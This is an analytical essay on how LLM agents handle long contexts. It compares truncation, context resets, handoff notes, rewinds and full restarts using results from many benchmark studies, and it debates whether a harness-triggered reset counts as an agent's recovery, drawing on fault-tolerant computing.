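| Accuracy per step | 10 required steps | 100 required steps | 100 required steps, 9 in 10 errors caught and redone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 90% |
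| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 59% |

If the task requires 100 more steps, the long context is a context dead end by any threshold used so far, but if it requires only ten more, the agent succeeds more often than not. At a threshold of 0.15, the long context becomes a dead end when 37 or more required steps remain. Having more required steps lowers the chance of success, whereas a larger budget raises it.

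The last column allows for correction. If the agent catches a share $c$ of its errors and repeats those steps, each step ends correctly with probability

$$\frac{p}{1-(1-p)c}.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $c = 0.9$, this is about 0.995, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6% to 59%. Repeating work adds only about five steps on average. Agents can often correct themselves, for instance by running a test and revising an edit. But if a long context also makes the model check less, as in the experiments with Shakespeare, $c$ falls along with $p$.

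Real models can complete long chains of steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute a cryptographic code through 196 dependent tool calls. At 99% accuracy per call, the formula predicts success in 14% of runs. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, though some were development runs that the researchers aborted. Success collapsed when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context.

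More capable models still lose accuracy as the number of steps grows. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing programs that simulate 3D scenes. In one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code scored about a fifth as high on tasks with 13 steps as on the shortest ones.

An agent whose performance is gradually declining can also fail abruptly by giving up. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models searching for answers to difficult questions. On one benchmark, GLM-4.7 gave up or submitted a wrong answer it had doubts about in 58.2% of its runs, often long before its context window was full. On another benchmark, such endings were more common in longer runs and in runs with a larger share of failed searches, even when the other factor was held equal. Harder questions probably explain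 part of both patterns.

Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching only lowered the rate from 58.2% to 57.8%. When the harness instead summarised the history each time it reached a set length, the rate fell to 1.4%, accuracy rose from 33.8% to 49.0%, and the agent made more than twice as many tool calls. Some of the failed runs may therefore have been context dead ends. But the harness summarised throughout each run, so Xia and colleagues did not measure whether an agent that had already given up would have succeeded with a fresh context.

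## What clearing the context restores and what it loses

Summaries kept GLM-4.7 searching, but a summary is only one of the things a harness can put in place of a long context. The operations differ in how much they remove and in whether they touch the environment:

| Operation | Context afterwards | Environment afterwards | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Instructions and recent text | Unchanged | Old text, such as early turns or tool results |
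| Context reset | Fresh | Unchanged | Everything it learned but did not save in the workspace |
| Reset with a handoff note | Fresh, plus the note | Unchanged | Whatever the note omits |
| Rewind | As it was at an earlier step | As it was at the same step | All work and knowledge since that step |
| Full restart | Fresh | Original | All work and all knowledge |

A rewind or a full restart can also include a handoff note. Compaction is similar to a reset with such a note, except that the harness usually triggers it.

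After most of these operations, an agent that has taken $t$ steps continues from the joint state $(e_i, m_j + n)$, where $e_i$ is the environment as it was after step $i$, $m_j$ is the context as it was after step $j$, and $n$ is a note that the harness adds. A context reset has $i = t$ and $j = 0$, a rewind has $i = j$, and a full restart has $i = j = 0$. Truncation doesn't fit this pattern, because it removes the oldest text and keeps the newest.

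*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar operator that always returns the environment and the context to the same step. It covers rewinds and full restarts, but not context resets, which return the context to an earlier step and leave the files as they are.

### When clearing pays

With $b$ steps left, an operation is worth doing if

$$V_{b-k}(e_i,\, m_j + n) > V_b(e_t,\, m_t),$$

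where $k$ is the number of steps that the operation itself uses up, for instance to write the note. The left-hand side already includes the cost of rereading files, since the new session spends its own steps on that. If several operations satisfy the inequality, the best is the one with the highest value.

A harness can't observe either side of the comparison during a run, and estimating both as Shen and colleagues did would take far more work than finishing the task. Harnesses therefore act on signals that tend to accompany a low continuation value, such as repeated failures on the same test, a very long response, low stated confidence or a request from the agent.

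Such a signal only has to help on average. If a share $p$ of the runs that trigger a reset would have succeeded without it, and a share $q$ succeed after it, resetting raises the success rate of those runs by $q - p$, even though it ruins some that were going well. In a context dead end, $p$ is near zero, so resetting sacrifices almost no successes. The decision is harder when an agent is doing badly but still has a fair chance of succeeding.

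### A formula for retrying with the failure in view

How much does it cost an agent to retry with its failed attempt still in the context? Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, offers a formula, published in May 2026 as the Context-Contaminated Restart Model. It goes as follows:

1. An attempt consists of $T$ tool calls, and it succeeds only if all of them do.
2. In a clean context each call fails independently with probability $\varepsilon_0$, so an attempt succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$.
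3. After any failed attempt, the context is contaminated and each call fails with a higher probability $\varepsilon_1$. An attempt then succeeds with probability $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$.
4. The agent fails $K$ attempts in a row only if it fails the clean one and then all $K-1$ contaminated ones.

The chance of success within $K$ attempts is therefore

$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}.$$

If the harness cleared the context before every attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance would be $1 - (1-p_0)^K$. Clearing gains the difference,

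$$(1-p_0)\left[(1-p_1)^{K-1} - (1-p_0)^{K-1}\right],$$

which is positive whenever $p_1 < p_0$ and $K \ge 2$. (Yang's proof of this has a sign slip, but the result holds. A further theorem, on how long each attempt should be, mistakes the worst choice for the best one and is better ignored.)

Yang applies the formula to figures from Verdent, a company that makes a coding agent. On SWE-bench Verified the agent solved 76.1% of the issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. With $p_0 = 0.761$ and $p_1 = 0.113$, the formula gives

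$$1 - 0.239 \times 0.887^2 \approx 0.812,$$

whereas three independent clean attempts would give $1 - 0.239^3 \approx 0.986$. On this account, a failed attempt in the context cuts the chance of the next one from 76% to 11%, and clearing it would raise the final score by 17 points.

The match with 81.2% is no evidence for the model, because Yang calculated $p_1$ from that same figure, and one free parameter can always reproduce one number. The failed attempts also may not have stayed in the context. Verdent's description mentions "three consecutive attempts on the same issue", which Yang takes to mean that the attempts shared a context.

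A model without any contamination fits just as well. Suppose that 18.8% of the issues are beyond the agent, and that it solves each of the others with probability 0.937 on every attempt. The two models then agree on everything Verdent measured and disagree about the rest:

| Attempts | Contaminated context | Some issues beyond the agent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 76.1% | 76.1% |
| Three | 81.2% | 81.2% |
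| Five | 85.2% | 81.2% |
| Three, context cleared each time | 98.6% | 81.2% |

Data for either of the last two rows would distinguish the models, but Yang has none for Verdent's agent. Results from two other coding agents, both of which made fresh retries, show that independence is a poor assumption. USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, but the five-attempt figure would be 86.7% if attempts were independent. OpenHands went from 26.8% to 44.1%, compared with an expected 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to some tasks being harder than others, which is surely right, but the same must be true of Verdent's issues.

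The real loss from contamination on SWE-bench is probably much smaller than 17 points. When Shen and colleagues restarted failing runs, success rose from 26% to 39%, a much smaller gain than a rise from 11% to 76%.

### Facts the agent can't look up again

The restart model assumes that clearing the context removes only contamination. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) measured a case in which the deleted text contains something the agent needs.

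In each of 200 artificial episodes, the agent saw a fact early on, worked through a series of routine steps, and then had to choose among ten actions, only one of which matched the fact. The harness kept either the full history or only the most recent turns, up to 24,000 tokens, by which time the fact was gone. In one version of the task a lookup action could show the fact again, and in the other nothing could. OpenAI's low-cost model gpt-6-luna made the right choice this often:

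| | Full history | Recent turns only |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can look the fact up again | 100% | 100% |
| The agent cannot look it up again | 100% | 7.5% |

With ten options, guessing is right about 10% of the time. When the agent could look the fact up, it did so about once per episode and lost only some effort. Anthropic's claude-haiku-5-5 showed the same contrast. It chose correctly 200 times out of 200 in one condition and 0 out of 200 in the other, where it declined to choose instead of guessing as gpt-6-luna did.

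A coding agent can look up most facts again because they are in the files. This fits the results of *CompAct-Bench*, in which losing the history did much less damage in coding than in web search. But the agent can't reread a remark by the user, the output of a command that no longer runs, or its own reasons for rejecting an approach.

Asking the model to choose what to write down and carry forward helped only a little, raising success without a lookup from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model used the fact every time its notes contained it, but it picked that fact to write down in only 21.5% of the episodes. In the others, it did about as well as guessing.

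A harness that also summarised the dropped turns had a 92% success rate with facts the model had worked out from clues and 43% with facts it had merely seen, perhaps because working something out marks it as important. Lencevicius had not planned this comparison.

Truncation also cost more than keeping the full context. AI companies charge less for the beginning of a prompt if it exactly matches the beginning of an earlier prompt, because their servers can reuse the stored computation. Dropping old turns changes the beginning, so for gpt-6-luna the share of input that qualified for the discount fell from 94% to 48%. An episode cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much, even though it used 10% to 16% fewer tokens. A single context reset should cost far less than truncation, because new turns are only added to the end of the new context, which soon qualifies for the discount again.

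Lencevicius also tried several harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent must discover by playing. The benchmark comes with a plain harness, which drops the oldest turns, and a richer one, which summarises them and sends the model its own earlier reasoning. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games, the richer harness scored 63 points higher. Replacing the dropped turns with summaries, while still inviting the model to take notes, closed 86% of that gap. Summaries without the invitation closed 43%. Each figure rests on one run per game, so the exact percentages mean little, but dropping old turns clearly lowered the scores of an agent that learns rules as it plays.

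### Resets in search agents

What a reset destroys depends largely on whether a search agent stores its findings in files or leaves them in the conversation. *DR-DCI* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that answers difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The agent copies promising documents into a folder, then searches that folder with ordinary command-line tools.

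If the agent ends by saying it can't find the answer and puts its confidence at 70 or less, the harness deletes the conversation and starts a new agent on the same folder. This happened on 49 of the 830 questions. None of the 49 original answers was correct, and the new agent got 17 right, which raised overall accuracy from 71.2% to 73.3%.

Those 17 runs are among the better candidates for context dead ends outside programming. The evidence was apparently already in the folder, and the original agent had not used it. But Lu and colleagues did not ask the original agent to continue, so its continuation value is unknown. The new agents also did a lot of extra work. Each reset cost about nine cents, compared with four cents for an ordinary question, and a second look with the old conversation still in context might have solved some of the same questions.

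None of the 49 first answers was correct, as expected from an agent that says it doesn't know. This makes the signal safe to act on, because a reset can't spoil an answer that is already wrong. Another 127 runs ended with a low-confidence answer, and 27 of those answers were correct. Lu and colleagues did not reset these runs because, in a pilot, indiscriminate resets had turned some right answers into wrong ones.

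By the rule above, resetting all 127 would still increase the number of correct answers if more than 21% of the new answers were correct. Among the 49, 35% were. At that rate, the number of correct answers would have risen from 27 to about 44, even counting the correct answers lost to resets. Lu and colleagues don't report the net effect, so nobody knows whether the rate would have held across all 127.

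Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, tried the most drastic version of clearing the context on a web-search agent with nine billion parameters. Once the agent had written 32,768 tokens without reaching an answer, the harness deleted everything except the general instructions and the question, up to three times per question. The agent had no folder of documents, so it had to start over after every reset.

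| Benchmark | Accuracy without resets | Accuracy with resets |
|---|---|---|
| XBench | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| WebWalkerQA | 35.9% | 35.9% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 38.5% | 40.4% |

On average the resets had no effect. They may have rescued some hopeless searches and ruined about as many promising ones, as one would expect from a signal that measures only length. But Nong and colleagues trained only one of the two models with resets, and they switched resets off for both when comparing response lengths. If they also did so when measuring accuracy, the table shows the effect of training with resets and is little evidence of how a reset affects a run in trouble.

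A less drastic truncation worked much better for the same agent. The harness kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions but only the five latest tool results, which removed 79% of the text. The agent's accuracy on the three benchmarks was 6 to 10 points higher than that of a model trained and run with every tool result in context, and it made almost twice as many tool calls.

Clearing the context can delete a result that held the answer. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which the harness had removed such evidence. In 44 of them, the agent had already written the relevant point into its reasoning. The other 11 runs, in which the evidence was lost, all had more than 40 tool calls, and runs that long are also where there is most reason to delete something.

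### Letting the agent choose the moment

In *Traverse* (Ma, Aster and colleagues, 2026), a search agent can decide when to clear its context. To do so, it calls a tool that requires a structured note on the evidence so far and the hypotheses that failed. The harness then deletes the history, and the agent continues from the question and the note. After every tool call, the agent also sees how many tokens and turns it has left.

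For comparison, they built a harness that compacts automatically at 90% of the context window, with a note in the same format from the same model. On 185 questions from BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions, the results were:

| | Agent decides | Automatic at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over three runs | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| Tokens in context at the first reset (median) | 67,500 | 231,400 |
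| Turns per run (average) | 218 | 112 |

The agent cleared its context much earlier than the automatic rule did. If its history had started to mislead it by then, the automatic rule would have kept that history for another 160,000 tokens. But the agent also searched for twice as many turns, and the extra turns alone might have gained it several points. A fairer test would give both versions the same number of turns.

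The agent did not learn this judgement easily. Ma and colleagues first trained the model to imitate good runs, which brought its accuracy to 60.4%, and then used reinforcement learning. When they rewarded every segment of a run for the final result, the model almost stopped clearing its context, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. When they gave long and short runs equal weight, the model cleared its context earlier and earlier and repeated its searches. Training only on the segment after the last reset produced the 65.2%. A reward at the end of a run evidently gives little information about whether a reset a hundred turns earlier was a good idea.

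Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its own estimate of its context limit, a habit called "context anxiety". Compaction did not fix this because it did not give the agent a fresh context, so the developers made context resets an essential part of the harness. The resets made the harness more complicated, slowed the runs, and used more tokens. They also worked only if the handoff note contained enough information for the next session.

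Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses those same resets as an example of how a harness builds in assumptions about what a model can't do, and how those assumptions can become outdated as models improve. A reset that helped Sonnet 4.5 may waste time with its successors.

BestHub's *How DeepSeek‑V3.2’s New Agent Architecture Bridges the Gap to Closed‑Source LLMs* also reports a better result with deletion. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 67.6 on BrowseComp when the harness discarded the whole tool history at the context limit, and 60.2 when it continued from a summary. The runs with deletion were also longer, averaging 420 steps against 364, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one in *Traverse*.

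It is unclear how much a handoff should contain. *ContinuityBench* interrupts agents partway through a task and has them resume in the same environment, given either nothing, a structured summary, or the summary and the full history of actions. The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash and did customer service, app and command-line tasks. Interruptions lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%.

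The summary alone beat the summary with the full history in 11 of 18 settings. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 about one time in four, so the result doesn't show that the history did harm. It does suggest that the history didn't help much, although it contained every action the agent had taken. These agents were not stuck when they were interrupted, and a stuck agent's history could well be harmful.

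### Going back in the environment too

Clearing the context doesn't repair files the agent has damaged. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent return to any earlier step, restoring both the context and the workspace. The agent picks the step and writes a note to take back with it, for example about an assumption that turned out to be false.

They tested this on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 hidden requirements. After every submission, the agent learns only the first requirement that its work doesn't meet. A run counts as failed if that requirement is the same for five submissions in a row.

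They started two new runs from each of 50 such failures, with identical copies of the context and the files. Both agents read that they had failed repeatedly and should try something else, but only one could rewind. The agents that could rewind recovered in 15 cases, and those that could only continue recovered in 4 (8%). Neither had a step limit, so the rewinding agents may also have worked longer. Still, this is one of the few experiments that start from agents stuck in their own history, and the 8% is a direct estimate of how often such an agent recovers without rewinding.

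A rewind changes both halves of the joint state, so the trial doesn't show which half had been the problem. Zhuang and colleagues also ran the full set of assignments with parts of the method switched off:

| What returns to the earlier step | Note carried back | Success with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Files and context | yes | 87.8% |
| Files only | yes | 65.9% |
| Context only | yes | 43.9% |
| Files and context | no | 51.2% |
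| Nothing, the agent always continues | – | 62.2% |

Restoring an earlier context without also restoring the files was worse than never going back. The agent's context then describes the files as they were before its later edits, and the agent acts on that description. This result is not evidence against a full context reset, because a fresh context contains no claims about the files that could be out of date.

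Rewinding without a note was also worse than continuing. The agents ran at temperature zero, so a restored context with nothing added would tend to produce the same action again, much as deleting a failed call did in Gumaan's experiment. The note adds information that can lead the model to a different action.

A full restart can carry a note as well. In the version that Zhuang and colleagues tested, a program wrote it from the evaluator's feedback:

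| Success rate | Continue | Full restart with notes | Rewind with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering assignments, GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 78.0% | 87.8% |
| Engineering assignments, GPT-5.4 mini | 33.7% | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 | 78.7% | 70.8% | 83.1% |

On the assignments, restarting worked better than continuing, but on Terminal-Bench it worked worse. Many operations in the assignments, such as deleting a database column, can't be undone with ordinary tools, so returning the files to an earlier state is unusually valuable there. On Terminal-Bench, restarting threw away more useful work.

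One assignment illustrates the drawbacks of each operation. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, generate a catalogue of image files, and leave six deliberately malformed test files untouched. In all but the restarted attempts, the problem began when GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue generator with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images.

- The agent that continued had repaired the library correctly, but it could not reproduce the original contents of the six files. It met 9 of the 10 requirements.
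- The agent that restarted got the six files back every time and lost its repairs every time. In 26 attempts it never met all the requirements at once, and it ended with 8.
- The agent that could rewind made the same mistake, went back to the step just before it, and kept its repairs. Its note warned about the setting, and it met all 10.

For the agent that continued, this was damage to the environment, which a context reset would not have fixed. A rewind restores only the files in the workspace, so it can't take back a message or a request to an outside service.

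In Yu and colleagues' method, RIR, the agent can ask for a rollback, but a separate call to the same model reviews the run and decides whether to roll back, and further calls choose the step to return to. The note deliberately leaves out the agent's current situation, because that description could be false after the rollback. For example, a remark that the agent is holding a key would be false if the agent returned to a step before it picked up the key.

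On ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method. Notes alone raised the success rate to 70.5%, a rollback alone raised it to 69.4%, and the two together raised it to 76.8%. The combined gain of about nine points is more than twice the sum of the separate gains. This agrees with the finding in *AgentRewind* that a rewind helps little without a note.

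When the reviews came at fixed intervals instead of adapting to how the run was going, the agent rolled back more often but succeeded in only 69.0% of tasks. Yu and colleagues prove that an agent that can return to any step can do at least as well as one restricted to certain steps, provided that it always chooses optimally. The difficulty is in meeting that condition, since poorly timed reviews lost most of the gain.

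The remaining budget also matters. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, the agents had only 24 steps. With Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three models, RIR scored 50.7%, while Reflexion, an older method that adds written reflections, scored 52.6%. Yu and colleagues suggest that the agent had too few steps left after a rollback to benefit from it. The gap is too small to prove that, but the decision rule predicts such a gap when $b$ is small, because the agent gives up finished work and has no time to replace it.

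## Whether a context reset counts as recovery

Suppose an agent repeats a failed edit until its harness clears the context, and a new session then finishes the task from the same files. The log is consistent with saying either that the agent got stuck and recovered or that its first attempt failed and its second succeeded. The choice of description determines whether the run counts as a success on a benchmark, and whether the benchmark measures the model, the harness or both.

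Researchers define "recovery" differently, so the literature doesn't settle whether a context reset counts. *Lost in Recovery* defines it as returning the environment to an earlier state, which the best open-source agent in that study managed less than 1% of the time. A context reset doesn't count under that definition because it doesn't change the environment. *Reset Is Not Recovery* says a model has recovered when it behaves as it would in a clean context. The "reset" in that title is a verbal one. Deleting the history does meet the paper's definition, but almost by construction, because the model then reads nearly the same text as in the clean condition. Neither definition requires the agent to finish a task.

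### The case for counting it

1. An agent is a language model together with its harness.
2. The harness cleared the context.
3. The agent then completed the task from the environment that the stuck session had left.
4. An agent that gets stuck and then completes its task by its own operations has recovered.

So the agent recovered.

It is reasonable to count the harness as part of the agent, but if everything a harness can do belongs to the agent, almost any rescue counts as a self-rescue. A harness may even call in another model when the first one stalls, as LoopRoute did for Jev. A defender of this view can fix the boundary before the run starts, so that the agent includes whatever the specification lists and nothing added later. That should satisfy a customer who will use the whole package, but it won't satisfy a researcher comparing two models, because the harness may have made the difference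 between success and failure.

The harness can also clear a context without detecting a problem. A rule that clears every context at 100,000 tokens, for example, applies to healthy and stuck runs alike. Someone who counts resets as recovery can reply that only the effect matters. That seems right for the average success rate, but it is less convincing for a single run, where the reset may have come at a useful moment by chance.

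Completing the task after a reset does not show that the reset caused the success. When Shen and colleagues continued failed runs without a reset, about a quarter of them succeeded too. The stuck session may also have produced nothing that a retry could use. In the Tornado case no file had changed, so each retry had to do the whole task, and "recovery" would only mean that a new attempt succeeded.

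Given the phrase "by its own operations", an agent whose harness reliably clears stuck contexts was only delayed and never in a dead end. If an agent's continuation value really was near zero, it almost never gets out by its own operations. So to say that something recovered from a context dead end, one usually has to distinguish a narrower system that was trapped, such as the agent without resets, from a wider one that got out.

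### The case against counting it

1. Recovery means that the process which went wrong puts itself right.
2. The process which went wrong was a model choosing its actions from one particular context.
3. A context reset ends that process.

So the success belongs to a new attempt.

Requiring the process to correct itself is stricter than the ordinary usage of "recovery". A patient who takes antibiotics recovers, although the drug does much to clear the infection. Software engineers sometimes deliberately rule out self-repair. In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed internet services that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. They put the off switch outside each component, so stopping it doesn't depend on its own code.

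But the patient still exists after the treatment, and so does the internet service. The sceptic can therefore stop requiring self-repair and require only that whatever failed still exists once the problem is fixed. This weaker premise is much harder to reject, and it is enough for the sceptic's argument if a reset ends the process.

A full reset may not end the attempt, since the context changes at every step and many harnesses delete parts of it as they go. The truncation that Nong and colleagues tested removed 79% of the text, and it would be strange to say that a new attempt began each time an old tool result disappeared. Anyone who thinks that losing 79% leaves the process intact and losing 100% ends it has to say where the line is. The sceptic can fairly reply that the two cases differ even if the line is blurred, because truncation kept the agent's reasoning and plans and a full reset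 keeps neither. But that makes the survival of the process a matter of degree, which a yes-or-no score can't express.

A stuck session can also help the next session succeed. For example, the agent might write in a handoff note that the edit fails because the file uses tabs. A researcher can check whether the note helped by running the next session with and without it, as *AgentRewind* did for rewinds. The sceptic has a strong case when the harness deletes everything and the old session's edits are useless.

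Both arguments can be sound once it is clear what each is about, because the model with its harness can recover even though the session does not. People may still disagree about whether a score should describe the session or the model with its harness, and about whether the two sessions belong to one agent.

### What makes the later session the same agent

If an agent is a model with its harness, the session after a reset belongs to the same agent as the session before it, but so does every other session with that model and harness, including a stranger's session on an unrelated task. The sessions share an agent only in the way that two people with copies of a novel own the same book, which is too weak to show that one continuing thing got stuck and then recovered.

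Letta's *Red-teaming the Context Constitution* (2026) proposes a stronger kind of continuity: "The model is ephemeral. The agent is not." On this view, an agent's identity lies in its memory, prompts, tools and experience, and the agent can continue after the model that runs it is replaced. In one test scenario, an administrator has replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 and asks the agent whether it feels like a new entity and would like to start fresh. By Letta's standard, the agent should say that it is still the same agent.

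This supports counting a reset as recovery only to the extent that memory survives. Letta's test agents have memory in their instructions and a searchable history of past messages, so they could lose a conversation and keep most of what Letta identifies with the agent. In a harness without such memory, a context reset leaves only the prompts, tools and files. Letta's view also conflicts with the definition of an agent as a model with its harness. If a stronger model takes over a weaker one's memory, Letta would consider it the same agent, but under that definition it is a different one.

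The clearest statements of the opposite view come from the models that Letta tested. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, "When this conversation ends, nothing of me ... persists." Another reply acknowledged a record of an earlier recommendation but stated, "This process did not make that recommendation." This is roughly the sceptic's position, but the quotations are weak evidence for it because another model spent up to 20 turns pressing the agents to disown their past. The position still has some merit. A nurse who reads the previous shift's notes knows which injections the patients had, but someone else gave those injections.

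Letta treats such statements as failures, arguing that an agent that expects to vanish has no stake in keeping its memory in order or honouring its commitments. That may be a good reason to train models to think of themselves as continuing, but it doesn't show that they do continue, since the belief could be useful even if it were false. The benchmark also scored only what agents said and agreed to under pressure, not whether agents with a firmer sense of continuity keep better notes or finish more tasks.

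Letta also wants agents to treat their memory as authoritative evidence about their past decisions. When an agent's memory contains a false note, this is safe only if the agent distinguishes what it decided from whether the decision was right. For example, the note "I concluded that the tests cannot run" may accurately record what the agent concluded even if the tests can run.

Copies are a problem for both views. Suppose a researcher starts ten sessions from the same files and six succeed. All ten share the same model, harness, notes and past, so any of these criteria would imply that the agent both recovered and failed to recover. It is simpler to apply the word "recovery" to a run, which has one environment and one history of resets. Benchmark designers can then score the run without deciding whether its sessions share an identity.

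### Restarts in fault-tolerant computing

Engineers have long accepted restarts as a way to keep software working. *Software rejuvenation* (Huang, Kintala and colleagues, 1995) describes how AT&T deliberately stopped long-running programs and restarted them in a clean internal state. Long computations restarted from a saved checkpoint, which made them more likely to finish. In Candea and Fox's design, each request carries the information needed to process it, so a fresh copy of a component can continue where the crashed one stopped. The request serves as a handoff note that the failing component doesn't have to write.

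Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues (2004), in *Microreboot*, tried this on an online auction site by injecting faults and then restarting either a few components or the whole server process. Most single components restarted in about half a second, compared with 19 seconds for the process. On average, 78 user requests failed with each component restart and 3,917 with each process restart.

Restarting a component causes so few failed requests that the site can tolerate many false alarms. If $n$ false alarms come before each real one, component restarts cause $78(n+1)$ failed requests, which stays below the 3,917 for a process restart up to $n = 49$. So 49 out of every 50 alarms could be false, and the site would still have fewer failed requests than with process restarts and perfect detection. Resetting an agent on a false alarm can do far more harm, because a run that was going well may lose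 findings that exist nowhere else.

In these systems, the service recovers and the failed component is replaced. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis et al.) describes the general pattern, in which a system's failure is a fault that the level above it has to tolerate. In the same way, a session can fail and the harness can tolerate the failure.

They also divide recovery into error handling, which removes the wrong state, and fault handling, which keeps the cause from acting again. A plain context reset does only error handling. This may be enough if the trouble began with an unlucky sample, because the next session will probably draw a different one. It isn't enough if the cause remains, such as a misleading file or a mistake the model makes every time.

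Candea and colleagues also distinguish "resuscitation", in which a site serves users again while its database is still wrong, from recovery, in which the data are correct too. They tested this by corrupting data in three ways. When a value was missing or impossible, a restart was usually enough. When it was plausible but wrong, as when two users' identifiers were swapped, someone often had to repair the database by hand. The distinction suits agents well because a false sentence in a notes file is also plausible but wrong, and it survives a context reset in the same way.

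The comparison with agents fails in several respects:

- **Lost work.** Internet services handle many short requests, so a restart interrupts only a few. An agent may have been working on one task for hours. Candea and colleagues suggest saving the state of long operations periodically, but warn that this risks preserving the fault.
- **Separation of state.** Their components keep everything important in separate stores from the start. An agent's context mixes facts, plans and mistakes in the same text, and the model that has to sort them may be the one that made the mistakes.
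- **The starting point.** A restarted program returns to its start state, which is often its best-tested one. A fresh session on half-finished files may be in a worse position than one on clean files, as the losses in *SWE-Residual* show.
- **Repeated actions.** Crash-only services need most requests to be safe to repeat. A new session that doesn't know an email has gone out may send it again.
- **Detection.** A crashed component times out or returns an error. An agent with a false belief produces normal-looking actions. Candea and Fox say that their design does not by itself handle data errors or components that misbehave without stopping.

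### Six cases

| What happens | Case for | Case against | Nearest equivalent in computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chooses to clear its context, then succeeds | Recovered | New attempt, though the old one ended itself | Recovery after detecting an error |
| The harness clears the context at a fixed length, then the agent succeeds | Recovered, if it was stuck | New attempt | Preventive maintenance |
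| A person opens a new session, which succeeds | The agent did not recover by itself | New attempt | Maintenance by someone outside the system |
| The harness restores both context and files, then the agent succeeds | Argument does not apply | New attempt | Rollback |
| The fresh context reads its own faulty notes and fails | Not recovered | Not recovered | Restart without repairing the data |
| An identical deterministic rerun fails again | Not recovered | Not recovered | A fault that recurs on every retry |

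A reset that the model itself chooses is the hardest case for anyone who doubts that a reset counts as recovery, because the session that went wrong also took the step that ended the trouble. Training methods differ in how much credit they give that step. ReTRAIL, the method in *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), trains agents to rewind, and it rewards or penalises a rewind the model chose as it would any other action. Ma and colleagues train only on the part of a run after the last reset, so the reset itself gets no direct credit. Both choices are about how well the model learns, so they don't settle what recovery means. Still, if the model recognised that it was stuck and cleared its own context, it seems fair to credit the model as well as the harness.

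In *Minimizing Completion Time of a Program by Checkpointing and Rejuvenation*, Garg, Huang and colleagues call checkpointing corrective and rejuvenation preventive. Clearing the context at a fixed length is preventive, since it happens whether or not anything is wrong. If it raises the success rate, that counts in the harness's favour. A run that was already stuck at the limit can reasonably count as recovered, but it isn't evidence that the harness can recognise a stuck agent.

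Avižienis et al. distinguish maintenance from fault tolerance by its need for an external agent. By that test, a user who opens a new session is doing maintenance. But Anthropic advises users to clear the context after two failed corrections, and a harness could apply that rule just as well. If the user and the harness would give the new session the same text, it has the same chance of success either way. A test with a human user can't show whether the reset would have happened without one. If the user also writes a better prompt, part of any success is due to the user.

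If everything is restored, including the files, the argument for calling a context reset recovery doesn't apply, because it requires the agent to finish from the environment that the stuck session left. In computing, this would be an ordinary rollback, and under the definition in *Lost in Recovery* the agent would have recovered if it had restored the files itself. Calling it recovery does no harm as long as nobody takes it as evidence of a context dead end, since the damage might have been in the files.

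Everyone agrees that an agent has not recovered if it reads its own false note and fails again. A third session might then find the error, correct the note and complete the task. In that case, the false belief began in the first session, survived in a file and ended in the third session. If that belief is what went wrong, the failing process continued after the first context ended, contrary to the sceptic's assumption that a context reset ends it.

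An identical rerun can't succeed because the second session resembles the first as closely as possible. To recover, a later session has to differ in something that affects its actions, such as a new random sample or a note about the failure. Avižienis et al. point out that if an error recurs on a retry, the fault is not intermittent, and that tolerating a persistent design fault takes a different design. For an agent, that could mean a different prompt, harness or model. If nothing can change, the harness should stop retrying. The recovery program on the auction site restarted larger and larger parts of the system, and notified a human if nothing worked or the same failures kept recurring.

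### A rule for reporting recovery

A claim that an agent recovers from failures, or a recovery rate, should come with five pieces of information:

- **The unit judged:** the model in one context, the model with its harness, or the two together with a human user.
- **The permitted operations:** for example context resets, rewinds, full restarts or help from another model.
- **Who triggers them:** the model, a rule in the harness, an evaluator that knows the run has failed, or a person.
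- **What persists:** files, notes, summaries and any messages already sent.
- **The budget:** whether steps, tokens, time and money carry over or start again.

An agent's score can depend heavily on which operations it is allowed to use. On the game MineSweeper, the agent that Ye and colleagues trained with ReTRAIL succeeded 58.8% of the time without rewinding, 63.5% when it could rewind, and 95.3% when it had up to three attempts and wrote reflections on the earlier ones. All three conditions had a limit of 60 model calls, including those spent on reflection, so a larger budget does not explain the increase. Reported success rates of 59% and 95% could therefore both be accurate for the same agent.

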